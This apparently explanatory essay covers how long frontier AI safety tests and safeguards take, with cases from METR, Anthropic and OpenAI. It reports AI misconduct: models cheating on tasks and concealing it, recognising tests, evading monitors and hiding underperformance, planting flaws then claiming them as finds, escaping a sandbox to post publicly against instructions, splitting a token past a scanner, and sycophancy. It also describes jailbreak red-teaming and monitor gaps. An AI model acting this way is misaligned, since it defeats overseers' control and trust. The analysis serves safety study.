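Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five days. When the paper came out on 18 February 2026, METR's tracker already included Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. On software tasks, Opus 4.5 had more than twice the time horizon of o3. Performance on software tasks is a poor guide to performance in the laboratory, but Hong and colleagues caution against using their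 result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

A company could not run such a trial before every release, but it could use one to calibrate its quicker tests, by checking how scores on written biology questions relate to what people achieve in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that the written tests exaggerate how much models help novices in practice. The gap between test scores and practical help may close as models and interfaces improve, so the company would have to repeat the trial from time to time.

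### One model with three time horizons

Quick tests have a different weakness, which is that they become too easy as models improve. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR has measured human times for just five of those and uses estimates for the rest. With so few long tasks, a handful of results can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most extreme published example. In June 2026, METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats the runs in which it cheated. The last column below converts the differences between estimates into months of progress, assuming that time horizons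 double every four months.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Progress beyond the lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | None |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 11 months |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given | More than 18 months |

None of these treatments is obviously right. Counting a cheating run as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success overstates that ability if it could not. Discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

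A developer using the 14-hour trigger and 40-hour danger level from the earlier buffer example would take no action at 11.3 hours. At 71 hours, the model would already be well past the danger level.

METR does not regard any of the three numbers as robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. This was probably the best judgement available, but it partly assumes that Sol followed the trend, and a safety evaluation is supposed to detect when a model doesn't.

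### Why new long tasks are slow to build

METR (2026) explains in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took its contractors eight hours or less, so it has had to build longer ones. In the discussion of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a commenter who identified himself as a co-author of the original paper wrote that the team had made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. This saved effort in 2025 but left little room to measure later models.

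Longer tasks are also harder to score, because they often involve things that no simple program can grade. A one-minute coding task might require a single short function, which a computer can check. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* points out that an eight-hour task tends to involve much more design taste, and that a month-long one may involve discussions with a client or code that other people can maintain.

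Evaluators can choose long tasks that avoid the problem. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a METR task that takes programmers about eight hours. They write custom code for graphics chips to handle trade executions while preserving all the existing functions, and a computer can check whether those functions still work. But the more a team limits itself to such tasks, the less its suite resembles ordinary research or engineering, where much of the difficulty is deciding what to do.

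Human baselines also take more work as tasks get longer. Three successful human attempts at each of 30 tasks, at 40 hours per attempt, would take 3,600 hours of skilled work, or about two years for one person, before counting failed attempts. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the tasks must double in length at the same rate, and so does the work needed for each set of baselines.

METR announced the 16-hour limit on 8 May 2026 and published an update with harder tasks on 20 November, six and a half months later. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have tripled by then. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account from MIT Technology Review, reports that some of the new tasks take people far longer than the old ones and that others are more open-ended. METR also asked models to design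 evaluations, but its staff judged none of those evaluations useful, so people still do this slow part of the work.

The new tasks have not settled the matter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who carried out the update, say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### From months of testing to days

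In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarised the report. According to City AM, testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one tester called the change reckless.

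When a journalist asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework. OpenAI saves time by automating tests, and both OpenAI and Google reuse earlier assessments when a new model is similar enough.

Automation works well for known dangers. If a test that took a week by hand now takes a day, the developer loses nothing by finishing early. But an automated test can find only what its designers thought to look for, and experts are most valuable for problems nobody has written a test for yet.

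A short deadline can greatly reduce the chance of finding a flaw in that kind of search. Suppose specialists take eight weeks on average to find a certain flaw, and their chance of finding it in the next week stays the same however long they have already searched. They then have a 96% chance of finding it within 26 weeks but only a 12% chance within one week. Eight independent teams could raise the one-week chance to 63% if none of them needed time to learn how the model behaves. In practice they would need that time, so extra staff can make up for only some of the lost weeks.

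Reusing results is reasonable for a minor update, but small changes add up. Seven updates that each lengthen the time horizon by 10% almost double it, even though no single update looks important. The developer should compare each new version with the last model it tested fully, as Anthropic's old fourfold rule required, not just with the previous version.

Mistakes are harder to correct when a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download. *The problem with DeepSeek*, from the newsletter Transformer, reports finding no mention of safety tests in the documents that the Chinese company DeepSeek published with its open-weight model v3.2. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them, and Transformer thought v3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. Still, if a later test had revealed a serious danger, DeepSeek could not have recalled the model.

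### Testing before training ends

Testing can also start weeks earlier if it uses an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training ends. But a later version may be more capable, as AISI found with Claude Mythos Preview. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, which removes this source of error.

A sensible compromise is to do most of the work on a late checkpoint and then repeat the tests closest to a capability threshold on the finished model. By the formula from the biology trial, the developer needs about 420 runs of each version to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 40% to 50%. A conclusive biology trial needs about as many participants per group, but METR's figures suggest that a computer could complete the runs in about a day. The real number would be somewhat higher because repeated attempts at one task are not fully independent.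 The expert red-teaming would still apply only to the earlier version unless the specialists repeated it on the finished model.

Outside groups are now gaining access during training. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had promised this without naming a partner or setting terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as partners. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that, depending on the assessment, these groups can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible.

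On 12 September, Altman had pledged embedded evaluators with employee-level access, so the agreements took about nine weeks. If the assessors stay, they shouldn't have to renegotiate access for every new model, which would remove one of the delays that computing power can't shorten. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of groups but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

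### When a model recognises the test

More time and earlier access will not help much if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. In its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed substantial evaluation awareness (the ability to recognise a test), including reasoning about the test environment. This awareness makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it does not prove that Sol changed its behaviour as a result.

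Running the same kind of test more often does not solve the problem. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 5% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and follows the rules in all of those. Evaluators will then find violations in about 0.5% of tests. Running 10,000 tests instead of 1,000 would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be a tenth of the true rate, because repetition averages out only random errors, and test recognition lowers the measured rate in every batch.

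A rapid cycle may even make the problem worse. If the developer finds bad behaviour, then retrains the model and repeats the test until the result is clean, the training may have removed the behaviour or may have taught the model when to avoid it. The repeated test gives the same result in both cases.

Sol cheated and concealed it in fairly obvious ways. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents, because the same methods might catch something more serious. METR would worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

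However, fewer incidents could also mean that the model really had improved. Evaluators can separate the two explanations only with evidence that does not depend on the model mistaking a test for real work. METR credits OpenAI with two practices that provide some of this evidence. The company extensively monitors how its staff use models internally, and it avoids training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. But METR thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot show whether a model is merely getting better at evading its monitors, because checking that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

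OpenAI's embedded assessors could provide part of that check. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this, according to ITPro. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Observing a model doing real work avoids the artificiality of a test, but it may reveal a problem only after some damage has occurred.

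## How long safeguards take to build and verify

When a developer finds a dangerous ability, in a test or in real use, it has to build a safeguard and then show that the safeguard works. A company can restrict access to a model within a day, but it may need years to protect the model's weights from a determined state. The table gives a documented example of each main kind of safeguard. The last column shows how much a time horizon would grow during the time each safeguard took if it doubled every four months.

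| Safeguard | Example | Time taken | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| New access rule | OpenAI's conditions for internal work with Astra, August 2026 | About a day | Less than 1% |
| Adjusted filter | Anthropic's fixes for newly found jailbreaks, 2025 | 1 to 10 days | Up to 6% |
| Retrained behaviour | Stricter alignment training at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Two weeks to prepare, plus the training | At least 8% |
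| New classifier system | Anthropic's filters against weapons questions, early 2025 to May 2025 | A few months, after earlier research | About 1.7-fold in three months |
| Protection of weights | Anthropic's security against non-state thieves, September 2023 to May 2025 | 20 months | 32-fold |

### Why some safeguards take longer than others

An access rule is quick to introduce because it leaves the model unchanged. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The company was already pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Meeting those requirements took much longer than writing them. Eleven days later, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical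 capabilities* (2026), a significant number of workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments.

Engineers can change a filter quickly if it runs separately from the main model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that such changes often take 1 to 10 days. An attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may require a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months.

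To retrain a model's behaviour, developers need examples of what it does wrong and a reliable way to grade its attempts. They then have to run the training and repeat their tests, because training that removes one habit can change others. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI recounts that it then paused some of its training for two weeks and used the time to strengthen its alignment training, network isolation and monitoring.

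A new classifier system takes months to build and test because the developer has to decide what to block, produce training data, and make the classifiers efficient enough to run on live conversations. The developer also has to give attackers enough time to look for weaknesses.

Protecting weights is slowest because a thief can get in through any part of the company, including laptops, offices, suppliers and cloud servers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 security controls the company added. One gives employees only temporary access to weights, and only after a second person approves it. Anthropic had discussed this control in a July 2023 post, almost two years before the report.

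Another control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights took up two terabytes, for example, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. At ten megabits per second, the theft would take almost 19 days, giving security staff far more time to notice. But engineers can lower the limit only after they find the legitimate data flows that would exceed it. Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary.

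Even these controls do not cover states that specifically target the company. In February 2026, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that security against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers is "currently not possible". RAND expects that such security will probably require help from national security agencies. A company therefore can't wait until a model is dangerous to start work on this level of protection.

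### Twenty months to ASL-3

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a package of safeguards against the misuse and theft of models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version of the company's scaling policy, which the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dates to 19 September 2023, already described ASL-3 in some detail. At the time, almost anyone could easily find a universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that gets past a model's restrictions on a wide range of questions.

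The final stage was much shorter. In early 2025, Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be safely below the threshold, but the model had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. The company decided to protect its next leading model under ASL-3 whether or not tests showed this was necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready in time and to start finding their faults. It activated them in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, while still investigating whether that model needed them. Version 2.2 of the policy required Anthropic to treat a model as past the threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it.

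Anthropic's safeguards against misuse are based on a threat model in which a novice needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, so one leaked answer matters much less than a reliable way to get many. To build its classifiers, Anthropic listed prohibited uses, allowed uses, and uses that were acceptable but close to harmful. It then generated artificial conversations of all three kinds and trained language models on them to block harmful requests and answers.

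Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the classifiers. In more than 3,000 hours, none found a universal jailbreak that extracted as much detail as an unguarded model would give, but that is only about seven and a half hours per invited person. In a later public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and four got past them on all eight. Those four each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50. Many short attempts may therefore miss an attack that one person could find in a couple of weeks, which limits how quickly a developer can test such a system.

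Fifty hours is a modest obstacle for a group that plans to spend months on a weapon. But Anthropic told the red-teamers how well each answer scored, which is help that real attackers would lack. Even with answers to seven questions, the red-teamers needed at least three more hours of active work to get the eighth. At that rate, two dozen more answers would take 72 hours.

The jailbroken answers were also less complete than an unguarded model's, earning about 70% as many points for useful detail on average across the eight questions. As Anthropic acknowledges, part of that gap arose because people moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark. A real attacker might therefore do better.

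The challenge also tested a different system from the one Anthropic launched. The production classifiers were smaller, flagged harmless requests less often, and at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic therefore tested release candidates with its own staff, outside partners and a bug bounty that paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic reported that it had a remedy for each.

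Anthropic kept working on the safeguards after activating them. Its published goals for 2026 include developing a largely automated red-teaming method that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bounty programme do. The eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which it later disclosed, was a reason to keep looking. Months of testing before a launch cannot guarantee that every part of a safeguard will keep working.

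### Updating a defence from a few attacks

ASL-3 depends on blocking new jailbreaks quickly, because Anthropic never expected its classifiers to stop all of them. This approach draws on *Rapid Response* (Peng and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model writes many variations on each observed attack and the defender trains a classifier to block them all. Anthropic reports that this substantially reduces the success of similar attacks but helps less against different ones.

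How much protection this gives depends on three times. Let T be the average number of days attackers need to find a new jailbreak after defenders close the last one. Let D be the number of days before defenders notice it and F the number they need for a fix. The share of time during which a jailbreak works is then:

exposure = (D + F) / (T + D + F)

Suppose a new jailbreak appears 60 days after each fix. If defenders notice it at once, the system is exposed 14% of the time when a fix takes ten days and less than 2% when it takes one. If they take 30 days to notice, the figures rise to 40% and 34%. Faster patching then helps little, because each jailbreak still works for at least a month, which is long enough for some of the projects that Anthropic worries about.

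Anthropic looks for jailbreaks by reviewing past conversations with more powerful classifiers, and it pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets. These measures should shorten D for a jailbreak that people share or use often, but a careful group that finds its own jailbreak and tells nobody is much harder to detect.

OpenAI has since tested how well defences generalise to attacks absent from training. It used automated attackers to train Astra, then tested the model on a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them from an attacker kept out of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if every failure came from the unfamiliar attacker, Astra would have refused 83% of that attacker's prompts. For high-risk biology prompts, refusals rose from 5.8% to 97.3%.

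The comparison is biased in Astra's favour because the attackers wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI also ran the model without its classifiers. Still, the 83% result against an unfamiliar attacker suggests that the model learned more in training than how to resist known tricks.

Outside testers keep finding ways past deployed safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at Britain's AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. With Astra, OpenAI found that none of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks still produced a working attack on its test, but its searches turned up new ones. Rapid response is good at preventing known attacks from succeeding again, but developers can't use it to predict how soon someone will find a new one.

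### Astra's four weeks from warning to release

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It could do this so quickly because it already had most of the components. It had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since February. With GPT-5.6, it had added activation classifiers, which check a model's internal activity for signs of harmful content before the user sees the output. It already monitored its internal coding agents and its largest reinforcement learning runs. Some of Astra's alignment improvements came from changes to pretraining, so that work must have begun well before August.

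OpenAI had also started responding to the Hugging Face break-in before the warning about Astra. It had stopped frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then allowed each kind of work to resume after checking it. On 7 August, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Over the following weeks, it added stronger isolation and encryption, and required new versions to pass alignment tests before staff could use them.

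Activation classifiers monitor every token and pass suspicious activity to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra took up to 12 hours to break into a hardened operating system, so a total response time of an hour is reasonable for that kind of attack, but it would be too long if a later model could do the same in minutes.

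OpenAI built a similar monitor for customers, which can automatically pause or end a conversation. It also trained Astra to follow stricter refusal rules that the company can turn on for suspicious accounts. This training takes time once, but it makes later responses faster because the company can tighten the rules for an account without another training run.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met its critical threshold. The company's experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and turn them into working attacks without human advice. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to give a release date, but the rollout started two days later. The release was broad, but OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with more defenders to get access later through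 a vetting programme called Daybreak Blue.

Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access rule for vetted accounts. OpenAI therefore has to protect these accounts from theft almost as carefully as it vets their owners, and it requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

OpenAI made the final judgement on the safeguards itself. Its internal safety group made a recommendation, and its leaders decided that the protections were sufficient. Outsiders checked parts of the work:

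- Four private firms tried to jailbreak Astra, with feedback on which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.
- SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested refusals of biology requests. The safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol.
- Irregular, a security firm, measured Astra's ability to attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model found and exploited a flaw in a widely used database system.

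Irregular's findings show why Astra needs strong safeguards, but not whether those safeguards work. The firms' failure to find a serious jailbreak is more relevant to that question, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because every successful attacker in Anthropic's challenge needed more than 30 hours.

### What makes a safeguard "anytime"

In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues choose safeguards partly for how quickly they can be installed. Shah and colleagues are very unsure when powerful AI will arrive but consider 2030 plausible. Some approaches to safety might eventually offer strong theoretical guarantees, but nobody knows whether they would be ready by then. The plan therefore relies mostly on cruder "anytime" measures, which engineers can test now and add to current training and deployment when needed.

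Refusal training, monitors and access limits all fit this description. Researchers have not found a reliable way to remove a dangerous ability from a model altogether, and trying to do so may damage useful abilities too. Removal would be better in principle, because a jailbreak could not bring the ability back, but a developer that relied on it would have nothing to install if a model crossed the threshold next month.

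OpenAI could add Astra's monitor for customers soon after the warning because the monitor runs alongside the model and the company had already tried a similar system on its own staff's work. A developer with no such system would have needed time to invent one. The 27 days are therefore a fair estimate only for extending existing safeguards.

The anytime approach does not help with security against state attackers, which requires changes across a whole company and its suppliers. The approach also depends on future models being similar enough to current ones for the same measures to work. For example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning becomes less useful if the model learns to control what it writes. Under approximate continuity, the developer should have warning of this, but only if it tests the monitor on each new model.

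### Why a fix needs its own assessment

OpenAI found the problem with written reasoning when it tested Astra. In one test, it told models to write their reasoning in a certain way, such as in alternating capital and small letters. At comparable lengths, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to carry out sabotage, and that it can hide deliberate underperformance. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning in innocent-looking text.

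These were adversarial tests, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol when nobody told it to misbehave. A monitor that checks the model's actions as well as its reasoning is harder to evade. In a separate test with a planted security weakness, such a monitor caught every case in which Astra exploited the weakness. But a developer that had checked a reasoning-only monitor on Sol would have been wrong to assume that the result still held for Astra.

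A safeguard can also fail because it does not cover every route to the model. OpenAI's monitor for customers skips one of its older programming interfaces, because Astra cannot reason and use tools there at the same time. On another interface, requests without a lasting conversation identifier can trigger an alert, but the system cannot link them or pause the conversation. OpenAI's threat model also includes attackers who might split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests across several accounts. Testers who attack a single conversation would miss this.

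Stronger refusals may hinder legitimate work. After refusal training, Astra gave safe answers to 97% of dual-use biology questions (those with both legitimate and dangerous applications), compared with 91.1% for Sol. Refusals of harmless biology requests also rose, from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio, using its own questions and a version of the model with safeguards, found a rise from 1% to 4.7%. These rates are low, but biologists who ask hundreds of questions would notice the refusals and might switch to a less protected model.

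Some of these checks are fast. By the formula from the biology trial, testing each model on about 2,300 harmless requests gives a 90% chance of detecting a rise in unnecessary refusals from 1.1% to 2.2%, and a computer can run the requests in hours. More computing power can also speed up automated attacks. One part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 chip-hours on A100-class chips, which would take over eight days on 1,000 chips and less than a day on 10,000.

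Skilled human attackers are harder to speed up. If a jailbreak takes one person 50 hours to develop, the test lasts more than a working week, and it has to start again if the developer changes the safeguard substantially. Suppose a fix takes five days and testing it properly against attackers takes ten. If half of all fixes fail, independently of one another, the developer needs two rounds on average, or 30 days, which is six times what it would plan for if it counted only the five days of engineering.

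When OpenAI released Astra, it had put mitigations in place for the new jailbreaks it had found, but was still testing them against new and adapted attacks. On 9 September, six days after the release, it added a warning to its account of the alignment tests that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Some checking after release is unavoidable, because outsiders try things that testers did not. For a severe risk, though, the developer should count a safeguard as working only after it has withstood the kind of attack it is meant to stop.

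### Building safeguards before they are needed

A developer that starts building a safeguard when a model crosses a threshold must either hold the model back until the safeguard is ready or accept the risk in the meantime. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed for such a gap and required the company to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. Starting earlier avoids the gap, but some of the work may prove useless.

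A simple calculation shows when an early start makes sense. Let L be the number of months that the safeguard takes to build, d the cost of each month's delay to a finished model, and C the cost of building too early. If p is the chance that the dangerous ability arrives before a later start would have the safeguard ready, and the developer would then lose the full L months, starting now is worthwhile when:

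p > C / (d × L)

If a safeguard takes six months to build and verify, and starting early costs the developer as much as a one-month delay, the developer should start once the chance of needing the safeguard exceeds 1 in 6. This threshold counts only what the developer loses by waiting. If the developer might release the model without the safeguard, the possible harm to other people justifies starting at a much lower probability.

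Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are a good example of a reasonable early start. When Anthropic activated them for Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model needed them, and it said it might turn them off if the model did not. If it had waited for proof, it would still have been waiting nine months later, in February 2026, when its evidence on biological risk was still ambiguous and more capable models were already in use.

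Starting early had drawbacks. Classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. When ASL-3 launched, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks. OpenAI's research monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks, and the company warns that its safeguards for Astra may interrupt ordinary work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Safeguards continue to use resources and disrupt legitimate work for as long as they are in place, so an unnecessary one wastes more than the time spent building it.

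Developers can also correctly forecast when a model will become dangerous but be wrong about how. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs, and the ASL-3 classifiers target a person who asks a long series of questions. With Astra, OpenAI also had to prevent the model from attacking someone else's computers without being asked. A filter for weapons questions does little to prevent such attacks. Security controls are a safer early investment because they protect the weights whatever capabilities the model develops.

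Developers can reduce the waste by starting with work that is slow but cheap. OpenAI has not found that any of its models meets its critical threshold for biology, but it is already writing four scenarios of how an expert might misuse one that did. It also brought 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists together for two days to discuss the likely bottlenecks and possible safeguards. Engineers can then start building from a threat model that experts have already criticised if the forecast is right, and the company loses only some staff time and the cost of a workshop if it is wrong.

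## What gradual release teaches and what it reveals too late

A workshop of experts can list only the dangers its members think of. Developers look for others by letting a few people use a model, watching what happens, and widening access if nothing goes badly wrong. Access usually goes first to the company's own staff, then to trusted testers, then to a limited group of customers, and then to everyone.

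### From GPT-2 to "iterative deployment"

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the full version because it feared malicious use. It published larger and larger versions over the next nine months and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The stages differed only in model size, and each was open to everybody. OpenAI couldn't have reversed a release, because people could download each version and keep it.

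With later models, OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers and widened access instead. It explained why in a 2025 statement on safety, which *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes at length. If powerful AI arrived in one sudden leap, developers could only practise for that moment, and it would make sense to treat weak systems with great caution, which is how OpenAI now explains its handling of GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

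Gradual release assumes approximate continuity. thezvi supports the strategy for current models but doubts that assumption. He thinks GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 may all have been sudden changes, and that the most important ones are still to come, when safety methods may stop working just as failures become more dangerous. He also defends the caution over GPT-2, since nobody knew at the time that it would be harmless. He thinks iterative deployment is worthwhile only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop".

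Another argument for release is that users find abilities the developer missed. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompts of a model that OpenAI was already selling. Its accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Users could discover a dangerous skill in the same way.

### How many uses it takes to see a rare failure

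Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses and each use is independent. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. A developer that has seen no failures in n uses can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about:

p = 3/n

The table applies this to the stages of a release. The numbers of uses are illustrative.

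| Stage | What the developer can observe | Uses without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Long, real tasks on company systems | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Yes, quickly |
| Trusted testers | Deliberate attacks and specialist work | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Yes, if it knows who has access |
| Limited customers | Ordinary work on other organisations' systems | 3 million | 1 in a million | Yes, but customers lose a tool |
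| Everyone | Uses nobody foresaw, and people who hide their purpose | 3 billion | 1 in a billion | Yes for a hosted model, no for downloaded weights |

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes an automated audit in which another AI probed the model in 2,300 sessions. A failure that appeared in none of them could still have occurred in as many as 1 in 770 sessions. Anthropic later monitored its internal use of the model and found that it tried to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its responses. Clearly dishonest behaviour appeared in less than 0.0002%. For example, early versions sometimes planted flaws in the software they were checking and then reported them as discoveries. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one attempt to get around restrictions, a developer would need at least 30,000 responses. Seeing one case of clear dishonesty with the same probability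 would take at least 1.5 million.

A general release produces those numbers quickly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If each of them sent one request a week, 1.5 million requests would arrive in half an hour. But after a trial of 30,000 uses without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 10,000, which at that volume would mean 50,000 failures a week.

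The formula is optimistic in several ways. A thousand engineers who ask for similar code fixes provide far fewer than a thousand independent tests, and their requests reveal little about how the model responds to a lonely teenager. The formula also holds only if somebody notices every failure. If monitoring catches only a fraction d of them, the bound rises to 3/(nd). A monitor that catches one failure in ten makes the bound ten times as high, and if nobody can see the failure, no amount of use gives a bound.

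Measuring a failure rate by releasing a model also means letting the failures happen. If the true rate is 3/n, the developer should expect about three failures in n uses. That is acceptable when the failure is a rude answer, but not when it is a pandemic the model helped to start.

### Four days of flattery in April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

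OpenAI learned that several changes that each looked good on their own were probably harmful together. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this reward may have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Pre-release testing partly caught the problem, as some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The other checks looked good and a small trial showed that users liked the update, so OpenAI overruled the testers' doubts. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see a deployed model with goals so different from the ones OpenAI wanted.

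A larger trial would not have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery can raise that score. Adding more users helps only if the developer knows what to measure. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behaviour problems block a launch, and to try an opt-in test phase for users.

The company restored the old model within about five days of starting the rollout, but it could not undo the effects of any bad advice people had already followed.

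### The model that spent an hour looking for a way out

Release to a smaller audience can be enough to reveal a failure if the failure is common and the developer keeps good records. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry, but its persistence also caused problems during limited use inside the company.

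In one case, staff had the model compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. But the contest's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its method. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

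OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. Nobody was hurt and the method was useful, but even though the company could stop the model, it could not take back what the model had published.

In another case, a scanner detected an access token, a kind of password, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. Each action could look harmless on its own, so a monitor that checked actions one at a time could miss their combined effect.

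OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and turned these incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. Staff then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught much more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published the account, but has not disclosed how long the pause lasted.

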